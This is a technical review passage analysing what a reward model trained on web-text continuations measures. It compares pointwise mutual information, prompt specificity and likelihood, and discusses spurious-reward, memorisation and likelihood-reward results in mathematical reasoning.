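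The most striking result is on MATH, where the three-billion-parameter policy went from 26.8% to 42.0%. But the policy also reached 39.9% in a control that Fan and colleagues ran, where the reward came from the same Qwen network with its random scoring layer, before any training on web text. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all four of their combinations, with the difference between the web-trained and untrained reward models in the last column.

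| Policy and task | Before training | Untrained control | Web-trained | Skywork 8B | Skywork 3B | Added by reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 26.8 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 78.9 | 81.2 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 42.3 | 42.8 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 0.7 |

Training on web continuations accounts for 2.1 of the 15.2 points the smaller policy gained on MATH. Across the four rows it adds 1.2 points on average. All four differences are positive, which would happen one time in 16 if the training made no difference. But each difference is small. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so 0.7 points is about nine problems. Each result comes from a single run and is the best of five passes through the training data, judged on the test problems.

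The experiment doesn't favour the Skywork models by much either. They beat the untrained control by 1.6 and 2.2 points on average, and they had an advantage because they and the policies all come from the Llama family. Malik and colleagues found that policy training can go much worse when the reward model and the policy have different origins, as they do for the Qwen reward model here. So the web-trained model may be a somewhat better judge than it appears here. The experiment mainly shows that this test is poor at telling reward models apart.

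### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found even larger gains from rewards that had nothing to do with correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 29.1 points, rewarding responses at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1.

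*Spurious Rewards* explains this as training strengthening a habit the model already had. Before training, the model wrote Python-like code in 65% of its solutions, without running it. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Even under spurious rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. The paper's later conference version traces this increase to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far one update can change the policy and can favour whatever the policy already does often.

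Others suspect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5's earlier training data included the MATH test problems. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards gave steady improvement, while random and incorrect ones gave little or none. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by identifying network layers involved in a switch from reasoning to recall. The evidence still conflicts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent gain and sometimes did harm.

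None of this transfers directly to Fan and colleagues' control, because their policies are Llama models. Shao and colleagues tested the same two policies and found that spurious rewards almost never help models outside the Qwen family. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* lists the three-billion-parameter Llama policy among the models that don't benefit. A random reward would therefore probably not have produced the 13-point gain on MATH.

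The untrained control differs from a coin flip because it always gives the same response the same score. Only its last layer, which produces the score, is untrained. If that random layer happens to give complete solutions higher scores, the policy can learn to write complete solutions. The scores need not differ by much, since GRPO divides by their standard deviation and so turns even tiny differences into updates of normal size. The benchmark figures also imply that this network could already score responses fairly accurately before its reward training.

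The low starting accuracy probably matters too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a gain from reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting alone achieves. Fan and colleagues report no such comparison. Their smaller policy initially solved 78.9% of GSM8K but only 26.8% of MATH, and all four rewards raised its MATH accuracy to between 39.9% and 43.9%, close to where the larger policy began. This looks like a problem that almost any consistent reward could fix. The cause may be the limit of 512 tokens per response, which would cut off long solutions before they reach an answer. If so, a reward that favoured shorter or finished solutions would raise accuracy even if it did not depend on whether the mathematics was correct.

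Memorisation could still affect the reward side. If the Qwen reward network has memorised MATH problems, it could identify their correct solutions without being able to evaluate new ones. That would raise the results of both the control and the web-trained model, and inflate the best-of-N results on MATH500.

### A first stage before human comparisons

Fan and colleagues also propose a more modest use for web continuations, which is to prepare a network for training on human preferences. They took three versions of the three-billion-parameter Llama model (the base model, the base model after reward training on web text, and Meta's instruction-tuned version) and trained each on the same mixture of four public preference datasets. The table shows how many points each gained on RewardBench 2.

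| Starting network | Mathematics | Safety | Other subsets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.7 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Base model after web continuations | 21.4 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 19.4 | 22.6 | 7.8 | 13.1 |

The web stage closes about 60% of the gap between the base and instruction-tuned models. These gains are measured at the end of training, so they don't depend on choosing the best checkpoint. But nearly all of the benefit is on safety, and the gain on the other non-mathematical subsets hardly changes. Fan and colleagues suspect that when the training data switch from web text to curated comparisons, the network forgets some of what it had learned.

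The experiment has no control in which the base model gets ordinary language-model training on the same 11 million tokens. The benefit could therefore come from learning to rank continuations or from more training on good mathematical text. Even if it comes from ranking, the result would resemble ELECTRA's in showing that the task builds useful internal features, which later training with human labels can turn into a judgement of quality.

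### Why mathematics is a special case

The 16.1-point gain on mathematics remains the hardest result to explain without some sensitivity to correctness. But in mathematics, a correct response is usually also specific to its prompt, because different problems usually have different answers.

Suppose 5 and 7 are each the answer to one exercise in ten across the corpus. After one equation, whose solution is 5, nine pages in ten give 5 and one in a hundred gives 7. The correct answer then has a PMI of log₂(0.9/0.1), or about 3.2 bits, and the wrong one has log₂(0.01/0.1), or about −3.3 bits. A score that measured only specificity would be much higher for the correct answer. To use this regularity, the network must be able to solve the equation, and most of that ability would have to come from its earlier training.

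The wool jumper example is different because bleach is bad advice for nearly everyone who asks, and the good and bad advice had equal PMI. The gains on mathematics therefore show that the score can favour correct responses when correctness depends closely on the prompt, but not that it would prefer good advice to bad advice that fits the question equally well. Separate results for the Factuality subset would be more informative, since a fluent answer with one false detail can fit its prompt as closely as a true one.

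## The view that the score tracks specificity to the prompt

The score may measure only how strongly a response is associated with its prompt. This could also explain the gains on mathematics, since correct answers tend to be specific to one question. The formula for the ideal score supports this view. With negatives from the whole corpus, that score is PMI plus an offset that depends only on the prompt, and PMI has no term for quality. Li and colleagues write of their captions that PMI "measures image–caption association, not correctness or preference agreement".

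The ideal score subtracts log p(y) because of how Fan and colleagues arrange the comparisons. They hold the prefix fixed and vary the continuation, so text that is common everywhere often appears as a negative, which lowers its score. Poole, Ozair and colleagues explain in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that if the continuation is held fixed and the prefix varies, the best score is log p(y|x) plus any function of y. A network trained that way could reach the minimum loss without learning how common a response is.

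### Why right and wrong answers can score the same

Li and colleagues make the argument with a small model. A response has a topic t and a version v, which is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. In their paper the context x is an image with its prompt, and by analogy it can be a prefix of text. The context determines how likely each topic is, written pₓ(t). The share of correct responses is η, which lies between a half and one and is the same for every context and every topic. Writing b(1) = η and b(0) = 1 − η, the probability of a response is

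$$p(t,v \mid x) = p_x(t)\,b(v).$$

Averaging over all contexts replaces pₓ(t) with p(t), the frequency of the topic in the whole corpus. It leaves b(v) unchanged, because b(v) never depended on the context. The ideal score is therefore

$$s^{*} = \log\frac{p_x(t)\,b(v)}{p(t)\,b(v)} + c(x) = \log\frac{p_x(t)}{p(t)} + c(x).$$

The ideal score does not depend on whether a response is correct, because correct responses appear more often both as positives and as negatives, by the same factor. This is true for any value of η. Even if 99% of web text about washing wool were correct, the ideal score would rate correct and incorrect advice equally.

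The plain advice and the bleach advice from the jumper example fit this model with η = 0.8, which is why they tied at 15 bits. Best-of-N selection between the two would depend on the network's errors.

Li and colleagues use the model to argue for training on edited copies of a response instead. One of their image-generation experiments fits this argument. They trained a model to score a prompt's own image above an image made for a different prompt, then tested it on human preferences between generated images. It was 52.7% accurate, while always choosing the more common label would give 53.2%. Both images in each test pair were made for the same prompt, so they differed little in their association with it. The result doesn't prove that the model learned PMI, because a model that learned an irrelevant shortcut would also score near 53.2%.

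### When the prefix carries information about quality

The cancellation needs the share of correct responses to be the same everywhere, and on the web it plainly varies. A worked solution in an edited textbook is more likely to be right than one in a hurried blog post, and the first 512 tokens often show which kind of page it is. The best reply to the cancellation argument starts from this variation. (The calculation is this report's own extension of the model and does not come from Li and colleagues.)

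Let ηₓ be the share of correct responses on some topic after the prefix x, and let η now be the share on that topic across the corpus. The lead of the correct version over the incorrect one in the ideal score becomes

$$s^{*}(\text{correct}) - s^{*}(\text{incorrect}) = \log\frac{\eta_x}{1-\eta_x} - \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

This is the log-odds of a correct response after this prefix, minus the log-odds in the corpus. Suppose half the prefixes are careful and lead to correct continuations 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and do so 50% of the time, so 70% of all continuations are correct. The table gives the part of the score that comes from quality, in nats, and includes two further prefixes for comparison.

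| Prefix | Correct after this prefix | Correct version | Incorrect version | Lead of the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | +0.25 | −1.10 | +1.35 |
| Average | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly careless | 60% | −0.15 | +0.29 | −0.44 |
| Careless | 50% | −0.34 | +0.51 | −0.85 |

After a careful prefix, the ideal score favours the correct version by 1.35. After a careless one, it favours the incorrect version by 0.85. So the score rewards quality relative to what the prefix leads one to expect. The incorrect version can score higher even when most continuations of the prefix are correct, as in the 60% row, because the prefix only has to be worse than average. If the question about the jumper appeared on a page of prank household tips, where the two replies were equally common, the ideal score would favour the bleach reply by log 4, or 1.39.

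If a filter removed every careless page and kept the careful ones, the corpus share would rise to 90% and the lead after a careful prefix would fall to zero. The score can reflect quality in this way only when the corpus contains both good and bad pages. Fan and colleagues trained on the higher-quality subsets of their collections, which probably reduced the contrast between good and bad pages without removing it.

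The effect is also small compared with that of topic. In the example with two kinds of prefix, knowing which kind the prefix is gives about 0.15 bits of information about whether the continuation is correct. On-topic advice about the jumper has a PMI of 15 to 25 bits. A network can therefore remove nearly all of its training loss by recognising topics, and may never learn the rest.

Negatives from the same page weaken the effect further, because a careful author's other paragraphs are careful too. If negatives from the same page as the prefix are correct as often as its continuation, the lead after a careful prefix drops from 1.35 to 0.81 when they make up half of the negatives on the topic, and disappears when they make up all of them. Fan and colleagues' batches contained many negatives from the same page.

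The preference for correct answers arises differently in mathematics, and more strongly. In the earlier example of an equation whose solution is 5, the correct answer leads the wrong one by 4.5 nats, more than three times the lead after a careful prefix. No single share η describes that case, since 5 is right after one equation and wrong after another. The cancellation applies best to errors that are wrong for everyone, such as popular misconceptions and bad household advice.

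The careful-prefix effect should be strongest when one person wrote both parts of the passage. On a question-and-answer page, an expert may reply to a muddled question, so the writing in the question is weaker evidence of the answer's quality. Prompts to an assistant are more like those questions than like the first half of an essay. But a network trained on chunks of web pages may still treat a badly written prompt as the start of a bad page and give wrong answers to it higher scores.

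### Evidence that flaws follow flaws

How much this matters depends on whether flawed text tends to continue with more flaws. The available evidence is indirect, since it comes from language models rather than from counts of errors in web pages. It is still relevant because language models learn from such pages what tends to come next.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) has the most controlled experiment. It gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99, and asked for a running sum as the words arrived one per turn. It then rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger the share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so the drop is not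 just an old error carried forward. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the conversation explains part of the decline but not all of it.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is training on next-token prediction, which teaches a model to follow a history of errors with more errors. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected, which shows that the effect can disappear with other training or more computation. The reward models of Fan and colleagues start from ordinary language models with one to seven billion parameters, the kind in which Sinha and colleagues found the effect. The effect may also require a task hard enough for the model to make mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter, which only adds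 1 each turn, stays accurate where the running sum fails.

Errors in the context also affect harder questions. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on each problem with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. For Gemma2 9B on 50 science questions, the rank correlation between these accuracies was 0.30 after two wrong turns and about zero after ten, when the model's normal accuracy on a question no longer predicted its accuracy after the mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Pro was steadier, with a correlation of 0.73 after two wrong turns on a different test. In a chat, however, a model may treat earlier wrong answers as evidence of what the user wants, which is different from predicting that a careless author will stay careless.

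Code is closer to the web-text case, since a program file is a single document that its author wrote from top to bottom. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) discusses an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2021) with Codex, a model trained on Python code. Larger versions wrote more correct code after subtly buggy prompts, but the gap in correctness between buggy and clean prompts widened with size. *Inverse Scaling* attributes this to the training corpus, where buggy code is likely to precede more buggy code, so a better predictor imitates the bugs more faithfully. The buggy prompt corresponds to the careless prefix in the calculation above, but the paper offers this account to explain the result and does not measure the pattern in the corpus.

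Two other results on code are larger but bear less on the question. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found that a potential bug in the partial program cut the models' success rate from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%, below the 3.9–9.3% they achieved with no partial program. But the models often wrote the same completions as before, and a completion that works after clean code can fail after buggy code. Much of the drop therefore comes from failing to work around the bug rather than from adding new ones.

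Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, gave models the code leading up to a line that programmers had once got wrong and later fixed. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% for normal code. On average across seven models, 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o the figure was 82.61%. The models may have memorised the old versions, and the code before the line need not contain any mistake. The results still show that the share of correct continuations varies widely from place to place. But if a line is difficult in every program where it occurs, η and ηₓ are both low, and the ideal score doesn't favour the wrong version.

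The running-sum experiment is therefore the best support for the careless-prefix effect, but it concerns arithmetic in a chat. The effect plausibly goes in the same direction on mathematical web pages, but its size there is unknown.

### PMI and rare words

PMI began as a measure of word association. *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) proposed it as a cheaper substitute for asking people which words a given word brings to mind, as an earlier study had done for 200 words with a few thousand subjects. Church and Hanks counted how often one word followed another within five words in news text, and compared that count with what chance would give. In 15 million words of Associated Press reports, "doctors" and "nurses" scored 10.7 bits, while "doctor" and "with" scored 0.96. As a rough rule, they found that pairs above 3 bits tended to be interesting.

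Their data also show the measure's best-known weakness, a bias towards rare items. They list the objects of "drink" found in about 4.1 million combinations of subject, verb and object. "Martinis" scored highest, at 12.6 bits, although "drink martinis" occurred only three times. "Drink water" occurred 43 times and scored 7.2 bits.

This happens because a probability can't exceed one, so PMI can't exceed −log p(y) or −log p(x). "Drink" appeared in 660 of the combinations, which limits the PMI of any object with it to 12.6 bits. "Martinis" reached that limit because all three of its appearances were with "drink". The score for "water" implies that it was an object about 1,800 times, mostly of other verbs. Common words have other uses, which lower their PMI with any particular partner.

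The limit favours responses that are improbable in the corpus, which includes most long ones. If "Call an ambulance" makes up one in a million responses, its PMI with a description of a heart attack can't exceed 20 bits, even if it is certain to follow that description. A long and useless home remedy is much rarer and could score 25 bits or more. Optimising for the score could also reward unnecessary detail.

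Church and Hanks also found their measure unstable for pairs with small counts, so they set aside those seen five times or fewer, although their list for "drink" includes some of these pairs. Later linguists changed the formula to give frequent pairs more weight. In one comparison on Wikipedia text, ordinary PMI linked "football" most strongly to words such as "midfielder" and "goalkeepers", while an adjusted version ranked "league" and "clubs" higher.

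Fan and colleagues' data contains far less repetition than Church and Hanks's did. Nearly every chunk is unique, so simple counting would give each true pair the same PMI, log₂ 7,200 (12.8 bits), regardless of how well the pair matches.

### Specificity as a cure for bland replies

Researchers in dialogue turned the same formula into a way of choosing replies. Early neural chat models tended to answer everything with "I don't know". Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, blamed the practice of choosing the most probable reply. When they asked one such model its name, it gave "I don't know" a higher average log-probability than "My name is Robert" (−0.91 against −1.55). They proposed to choose the reply that maximises

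$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y),$$

where λ sets how strongly to penalise replies that are common in general. At λ = 0 this is predictability, and at λ = 1 it is PMI.

Their first method subtracted the second term while the model was writing. This sometimes produced ungrammatical text, because it also penalised fluent sentences, which are more probable in general. They reduced the problem by penalising only the first few words. Their second method used the ordinary model to produce a long list of candidates, then reranked them by p(x|y), the probability of the message given the reply. This is close to best-of-N selection with a specificity score, and it mostly avoids the grammar problem because the candidates are already fluent.

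On Twitter conversations, reranking raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22, and the proportion of distinct word pairs from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges preferred the reranked replies by a modest margin. But Li, Galley and colleagues had told the judges to prefer specific replies, and the choice of reference replies favoured interesting ones, so both tests were partly based on the assumption that specificity is good. Film dialogue gives fairer evidence because the references were the next lines of the script. The first method raised BLEU there from 1.28 to 1.74, although both scores are very low.

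They tuned λ on held-out conversations, but λ is fixed at 1 in the ideal score of a reward model trained on web continuations. A slightly lower value would improve the results in the jumper example. At λ = 0.9, the plain advice scores 0.2 bits higher than the bleach advice, because correct advice is more common. The random string falls from 0 to −8. The repeated question still scores highest.

### How specificity contributes to quality

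The dialogue work shows why specificity is related to quality. A good answer usually depends on details of the question and would be a poor answer to most other questions. In the jumper example, PMI ranks the detailed advice above the plain advice and the courteous reply below both, as a sensible judge would. It fails on the bleach answer and the repeated question, which fit the prompt but don't help.

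Specificity therefore helps reject replies that ignore the question, but it is much less useful for comparing replies that address it. It can even count against a good answer. "I don't know" is the right reply to a question nobody can answer, and an honest policy may need to give it often, but it isn't specific to any one question.

Refusals are a similar case, because a stock refusal could follow thousands of harmful requests, while a reply that complies usually contains details of the particular request. A score that measured only specificity should therefore tend to rank compliance above refusal. The 5.4-point gain on the safety subset of RewardBench 2 does not necessarily contradict the specificity view, since the gain need not come from ranking refusals higher. The subset tests both whether a model refuses when it should and whether it complies when it should, and Fan and colleagues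 give one figure for the whole subset.

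## The view that the score tracks predictability in context

A reward model trained on web continuations could also be measuring likelihood indirectly. Its positives are whatever writers put next, so the highest scores would go to what a typical writer would put next, whether or not it helps anyone. Fan and colleagues come close to this view when they ask whether such training can by itself induce "mode-seeking behaviors", meaning that a policy concentrates on its most probable responses.

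The view is plausible because the networks start as pre-trained language models, which estimate at every token how probable each possible next token is. Their internal states therefore carry a lot of information about how predictable a text is. True continuations are more predictable than mismatched ones, especially just after the cut, which often falls mid-sentence. Training for about 220 updates might do little more than connect the scoring layer to the information about predictability. If so, developers could skip the training and use the language model's own probabilities.

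### Two ideal scores for one kind of loss

Fan and colleagues fix the prompt and vary the responses, which leads to PMI rather than predictability. Some papers on contrastive losses seem to support the predictability view. For example, the result from Poole and colleagues mentioned earlier, log p(y|x) plus a function of y, looks like predictability, but it applies when the response is fixed and the prompts vary.

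The result for a fixed response follows from the earlier derivation with the roles of prompt and response exchanged. The positive is a prompt that y really followed, drawn from p(x|y), and the negative is a prompt drawn from p(x). The ideal score is then log p(x|y) − log p(x) plus a free function g(y). By Bayes' rule p(x|y)/p(x) equals p(y|x)/p(y), so

$$s^{*}(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y) + g(y) = \log p(y\mid x) + h(y).$$

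The last step absorbs −log p(y) into the free function h(y), since both depend only on y. Because h(y) can be any function of y, this training determines how one response's score changes from prompt to prompt, but not how different responses to the same prompt rank.

In the jumper example, the courtesy (reply A) scores 20 bits above the plain advice (reply B) when h(y) is zero, and 14 bits below it when h(y) is −log p(y). The loss is the same in both cases.

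Do, Tran and Venkatesh (2021) use this freedom in *Clustering by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views*. They train a network to group images, holding one altered version of an image fixed and contrasting its matching image with other images. They choose a scoring formula that approximates log p(y|x), which amounts to setting h(y) to zero. That choice is harmless for their purpose, but it doesn't show that training a reward model would also give h(y) = 0.

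The two cases are easy to confuse in the literature because Poole and colleagues derive their bound with y fixed, but the indices in their printed formula for the loss hold x fixed. Anyone who matches that formula to the loss of Fan and colleagues, and then uses the ideal score given below the formula, will conclude that the reward model ignores how common a response is.

Contrasting in both directions, as in the image loss of Li and colleagues, fixes the score to PMI plus a constant. The score would have to equal PMI plus a function of x and also PMI plus a function of y, and those two functions can be equal for every pair only if both are constant. Fan and colleagues could add the second direction without computing more scores, because their grid already contains the ones it needs. Poole and colleagues describe another objective that also fixes the value of the constant, since its only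 optimum is 1 + PMI.

Because PMI is symmetric, it can also be written as log p(x|y) − log p(x). With the prompt x fixed, log p(x) is the same for every response y, so PMI ranks responses exactly as log p(x|y) does. The ideal reward model of Fan and colleagues therefore ranks responses by how well they predict the prompt, which is almost the reverse of ranking them by how well the prompt predicts them. The strict form of the predictability view is wrong about the ideal score, but the view could still be right about the trained networks, or about how they behave on the responses that matter.

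### Why plain likelihood does badly at the training task

A network that scored continuations by log p(y|x) alone would often fail at the task it was trained on. Suppose, with invented figures, that a batch contains a dense proof and a page of exercises written to a template. Without any context, the proof takes 2.5 bits per token and the exercises take 1.5, so over 1,024 tokens the log-probability is −2,560 bits for the proof and −1,536 for the exercises. Seeing the right prefix raises either log-probability by 100 bits.

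After the prefix of the proof, the true continuation has a log-probability of −2,460 bits and the exercises still have −1,536. Plain likelihood ranks the exercises higher by 924 bits because templates are easy to predict anywhere. Dividing by length doesn't change the order, since every continuation has the same length. Subtracting log p(y) leaves 100 bits for the true continuation and none for the exercises, which ranks them correctly.

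Training should therefore push a network away from plain likelihood whenever a batch mixes text that is easy to predict with text that is hard to predict. This push is weaker for neighbouring chunks of one page, which are often about equally predictable. Among those chunks, a likelihood score would usually pick the true continuation, and Fan and colleagues' batches contain many of them.

### When the two scores agree

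For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the lead in PMI is the lead in predictability minus the lead in marginal probability:

$$\text{PMI}(a) - \text{PMI}(b) = \big[\log p(a\mid x) - \log p(b\mid x)\big] - \big[\log p(a) - \log p(b)\big].$$

If the responses are about equally common in the corpus, the second bracket is close to zero and the two scores rank them the same way. In the equation example from the section on quality, the answers 5 and 7 were equally common overall, so the correct answer scored 4.5 nats higher on both. Gains on mathematics problems of this kind are therefore not evidence for one view over the other.

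Several full solutions to one problem often come close to this condition, because they share vocabulary, notation and format. The difference in marginal probability matters only relative to the difference in predictability. Replies A and B show a complete reversal, because the courtesy leads by 20 bits in predictability but by 34 bits in marginal probability.

Length is the most general reason the two scores rank solutions differently. Adding a sentence to a solution always lowers its total probability, but it raises PMI if the sentence is more likely given both the prompt and the solution so far than given the solution so far alone. Suppose 20 added tokens of explanation average 1 bit of surprisal each with the problem in context and 1.3 bits each without it. Predictability then falls by 20 bits and PMI rises by 6, so the terse solution gets the higher likelihood score and the explained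 one gets the higher specificity score.

Averaging the log-probability over tokens reduces this penalty on length, but it introduces another arbitrary choice. If the courtesy has 5 tokens and the plain advice 15, both get the same averaged score of −2 bits per token, even though only the advice answers the question.

The two scores also agree when the negatives are close to uniform. If every response is equally likely to be a negative, the denominator of the density ratio is constant, and the ideal score is log p(y|x) plus a function of the prompt. A uniform sampler is easy to build for a short list of possible answers, but for free text it would produce mostly random strings, so negatives taken from web pages are far from uniform.

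### How well an untrained judge does

Plain likelihood needs no reward training, so it is an obvious baseline. Li and colleagues compared a *log-likelihood judge*, which ranks responses by their probability under an ordinary pre-trained model, with their *probes*, small linear scoring layers trained on the internal state of a frozen model. Each method chose from 16 candidate answers to each of 500 hard questions about photographs. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer, with candidates from generators of two and eight billion parameters.

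| Selection method | 2B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Shortest response | 58.0 | 44.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Log-likelihood judge (2B) | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B probe | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| 8B probe | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Perfect choice | 94.0 | 88.4 |

With the larger generator, the untrained judge beat majority vote by 9.2 points and came within 1.6 points of the 2B probe, and that 1.6-point gap could easily be due to chance. A preference for short responses doesn't explain the judge's result, since choosing the shortest response did far worse than choosing at random.

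Majority vote is a measure of predictability, because it picks the answer that the generator gives most often. On many questions, most of the larger generator's candidates gave the same wrong answer. On average 85% of its candidates agreed on an answer, and the majority was wrong on 32% of the questions. The judge's probabilities came from a different network, the two-billion-parameter one, which was slightly better at these questions (68.4% against 64.8% when each answered once, taking the most probable token at every step). When the judge scored candidates from its own network, it did no better than the vote. Predictability therefore depends on which network's predictions one uses, and the judge's success looks more like the benefit of adding a second network than evidence that typical answers are good.

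The judge does badly on preference benchmarks. Multimodal RewardBench involves picking the better of two responses, so guessing scores 50%. With the four-billion-parameter model, the judge scored 57.1% and the probe 72.4%. One category mostly reflects response length (19.1% for the judge, 95.1% for the probe). The judge led in another category, questions about the content of an image (89.2% against 85.5%). Without those two categories, the judge scored 50.7% and the probe 63.3%. Li and colleagues had chosen the probe's layer using this benchmark, but the probe led by as much on VL-RewardBench (68.0% against 52.5%), which they had not used for that choice.

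The gap between results on the two kinds of test fits the condition on marginal probabilities. In best-of-16, all the candidates come from one generator and are similar in style, so differences in likelihood have a fair chance of reflecting the answer. Benchmark pairs often come from different models, and can differ in length and phrasing in ways that change their likelihood by far more than a factual error does. The judge also tends to score an original wording higher than an equally true rewording. This explanation would account for both results, but Li and colleagues don't test it.

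This evidence applies to text only by analogy. Li and colleagues also trained their probes mainly on edited copies of captions, which is a different task from picking out the true continuation. The near-tie does show that good best-of-N results are weak evidence that a model has learned more than likelihood. It doesn't show that the probe measures likelihood, because two methods with the same accuracy may choose different responses.

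Fan and colleagues' best-of-N results have this weakness, since none of their baselines is a likelihood score. They also sampled the candidates at temperature 1, where a policy draws each token in proportion to its probability and so sometimes picks an improbable one. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect of such sampling on one of the same policies, the three-billion-parameter Llama model. It solved 17.1% of MATH problems when it always took the most probable token and 10.8% when it sampled. A score that only avoided improbable tokens might recover some of that loss. (In Li and colleagues' test the corresponding loss was about one point or less.) A log-likelihood judge built from the same Qwen or Llama network would show how much of Fan and colleagues' best-of-N gain comes from avoiding improbable tokens.

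### Likelihood as a reward in reinforcement learning

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use likelihood as a reward for training a policy, with some success. They mostly don't reward the policy for writing a likely response, though. The policy writes out its reasoning z for a problem x, and the reward measures how probable a known reference answer a* has become:

$$R(z) = \log p(a^{*}\mid x, z).$$

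Rewarding an attempt by the probability it gives the reference answer requires that answer, but no program to check whether the policy's own answer matches it. It also avoids the main weakness of likelihood. The reference answer is the same for every attempt at a problem, so its marginal probability is constant, and predictability and PMI rank the attempts identically. Because these rewards fix the response and vary the context, their success is little evidence of how well likelihood ranks different responses.

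Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained two three-billion-parameter models on MATH and on DeepScaleR, another collection of mathematics problems with short answers, rewarding them with either the log-probability reward or the usual 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the trained policy's percentage accuracy when it always takes the most probable token ("greedy") and when it samples at temperature 1.

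| Policy and task | 0/1 reward, greedy | Log-probability, greedy | 0/1 reward, sampled | Log-probability, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 25.8 |

With greedy decoding, the likelihood reward works as well as checking correctness, and better for one combination. With sampled answers, it does 7 to 13 points worse. The logarithm explains much of this gap, because raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to the log-probability reward but almost nothing to expected accuracy. Policies trained on this reward learn to leave some probability on every plausible answer, so sampling sometimes draws a wrong one.

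*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) drops the logarithm and uses the probability itself as the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that this equals the average 0/1 reward for reproducing the reference exactly, with less random variation. In their tests it did well on short answers, but the policies learned almost nothing about long proofs from it, because the chance of reproducing a long text word for word is practically zero.

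The log-probability reward kept working on long answers, but only by becoming equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. On a set of mathematical proofs, the Llama policy's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and the policy predicted the reference proofs exactly as well as a model trained on them directly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that even before training, shorter reasoning tended to accompany a higher likelihood for the reference, which would explain why the reasoning began to shrink. Penalising short reasoning preserved its length but made the results worse. They note that Tang and colleagues eventually beat ordinary fine-tuning with a related reward, after about ten times as much training.

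Other work tries to make likelihood less sensitive to wording. *RLPR* (2025) found that the likelihood of the whole reference answer varied too much and was too sensitive to synonyms, so it rewards the average probability per token. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer have probability 0.9 and the other, an unexpected synonym, has 0.001, the length-adjusted likelihood (the tenth root of the product) is 0.46, while the average is 0.81. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) scores the policy's answer by how probable the model finds the reference after seeing that answer, which gives partial credit to answers close to the reference.

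The methods closest to Fan and colleagues' also use ordinary text as the reference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention work by Gurung and Lapata, who train reasoning on unlabelled books, and by Dong and colleagues, who insert reasoning into a text and reward the model for predicting the next few tokens correctly. Like Fan and colleagues, both groups treat the text that came next as a target, but they use it to judge the reasoning that precedes it, and neither has to decide which of two continuations is better.

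*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that rewards taken entirely from a model's own probabilities are limited by what the model has already learned, and contrasts them with rewards drawn from unlabelled text. Fan and colleagues' method is of the second kind, since all its comparisons come from web pages. But if training on 11 million tokens only teaches the network to score text by how predictable it is to the original language model, the reward model would contain little that the language model didn't, and the same limit would apply.

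## The view that the choice of negatives decides what is measured

Li and colleagues argue that a reward model learns whatever separates its positives from its negatives. On this view, changing the negatives changes what the score measures, even if the positives stay the same.

Suppose the positive for the question about red wine on a wool jumper is always the plain advice to blot the stain and wash it in cool water. If the negatives are random strings, a network can win every comparison by scoring fluency. If they are generic courtesies, it only has to detect words about laundry. If the negative is the bleach advice, the network has to tell good advice from bad. And if the negative is always the longer, more detailed advice, the network may learn to score short answers higher, although the positive hasn't changed.

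Dou and colleagues note more generally that a standard for ranking responses often has an opposite that reverses the order, so a training method without labels needs some other way to choose between the two.

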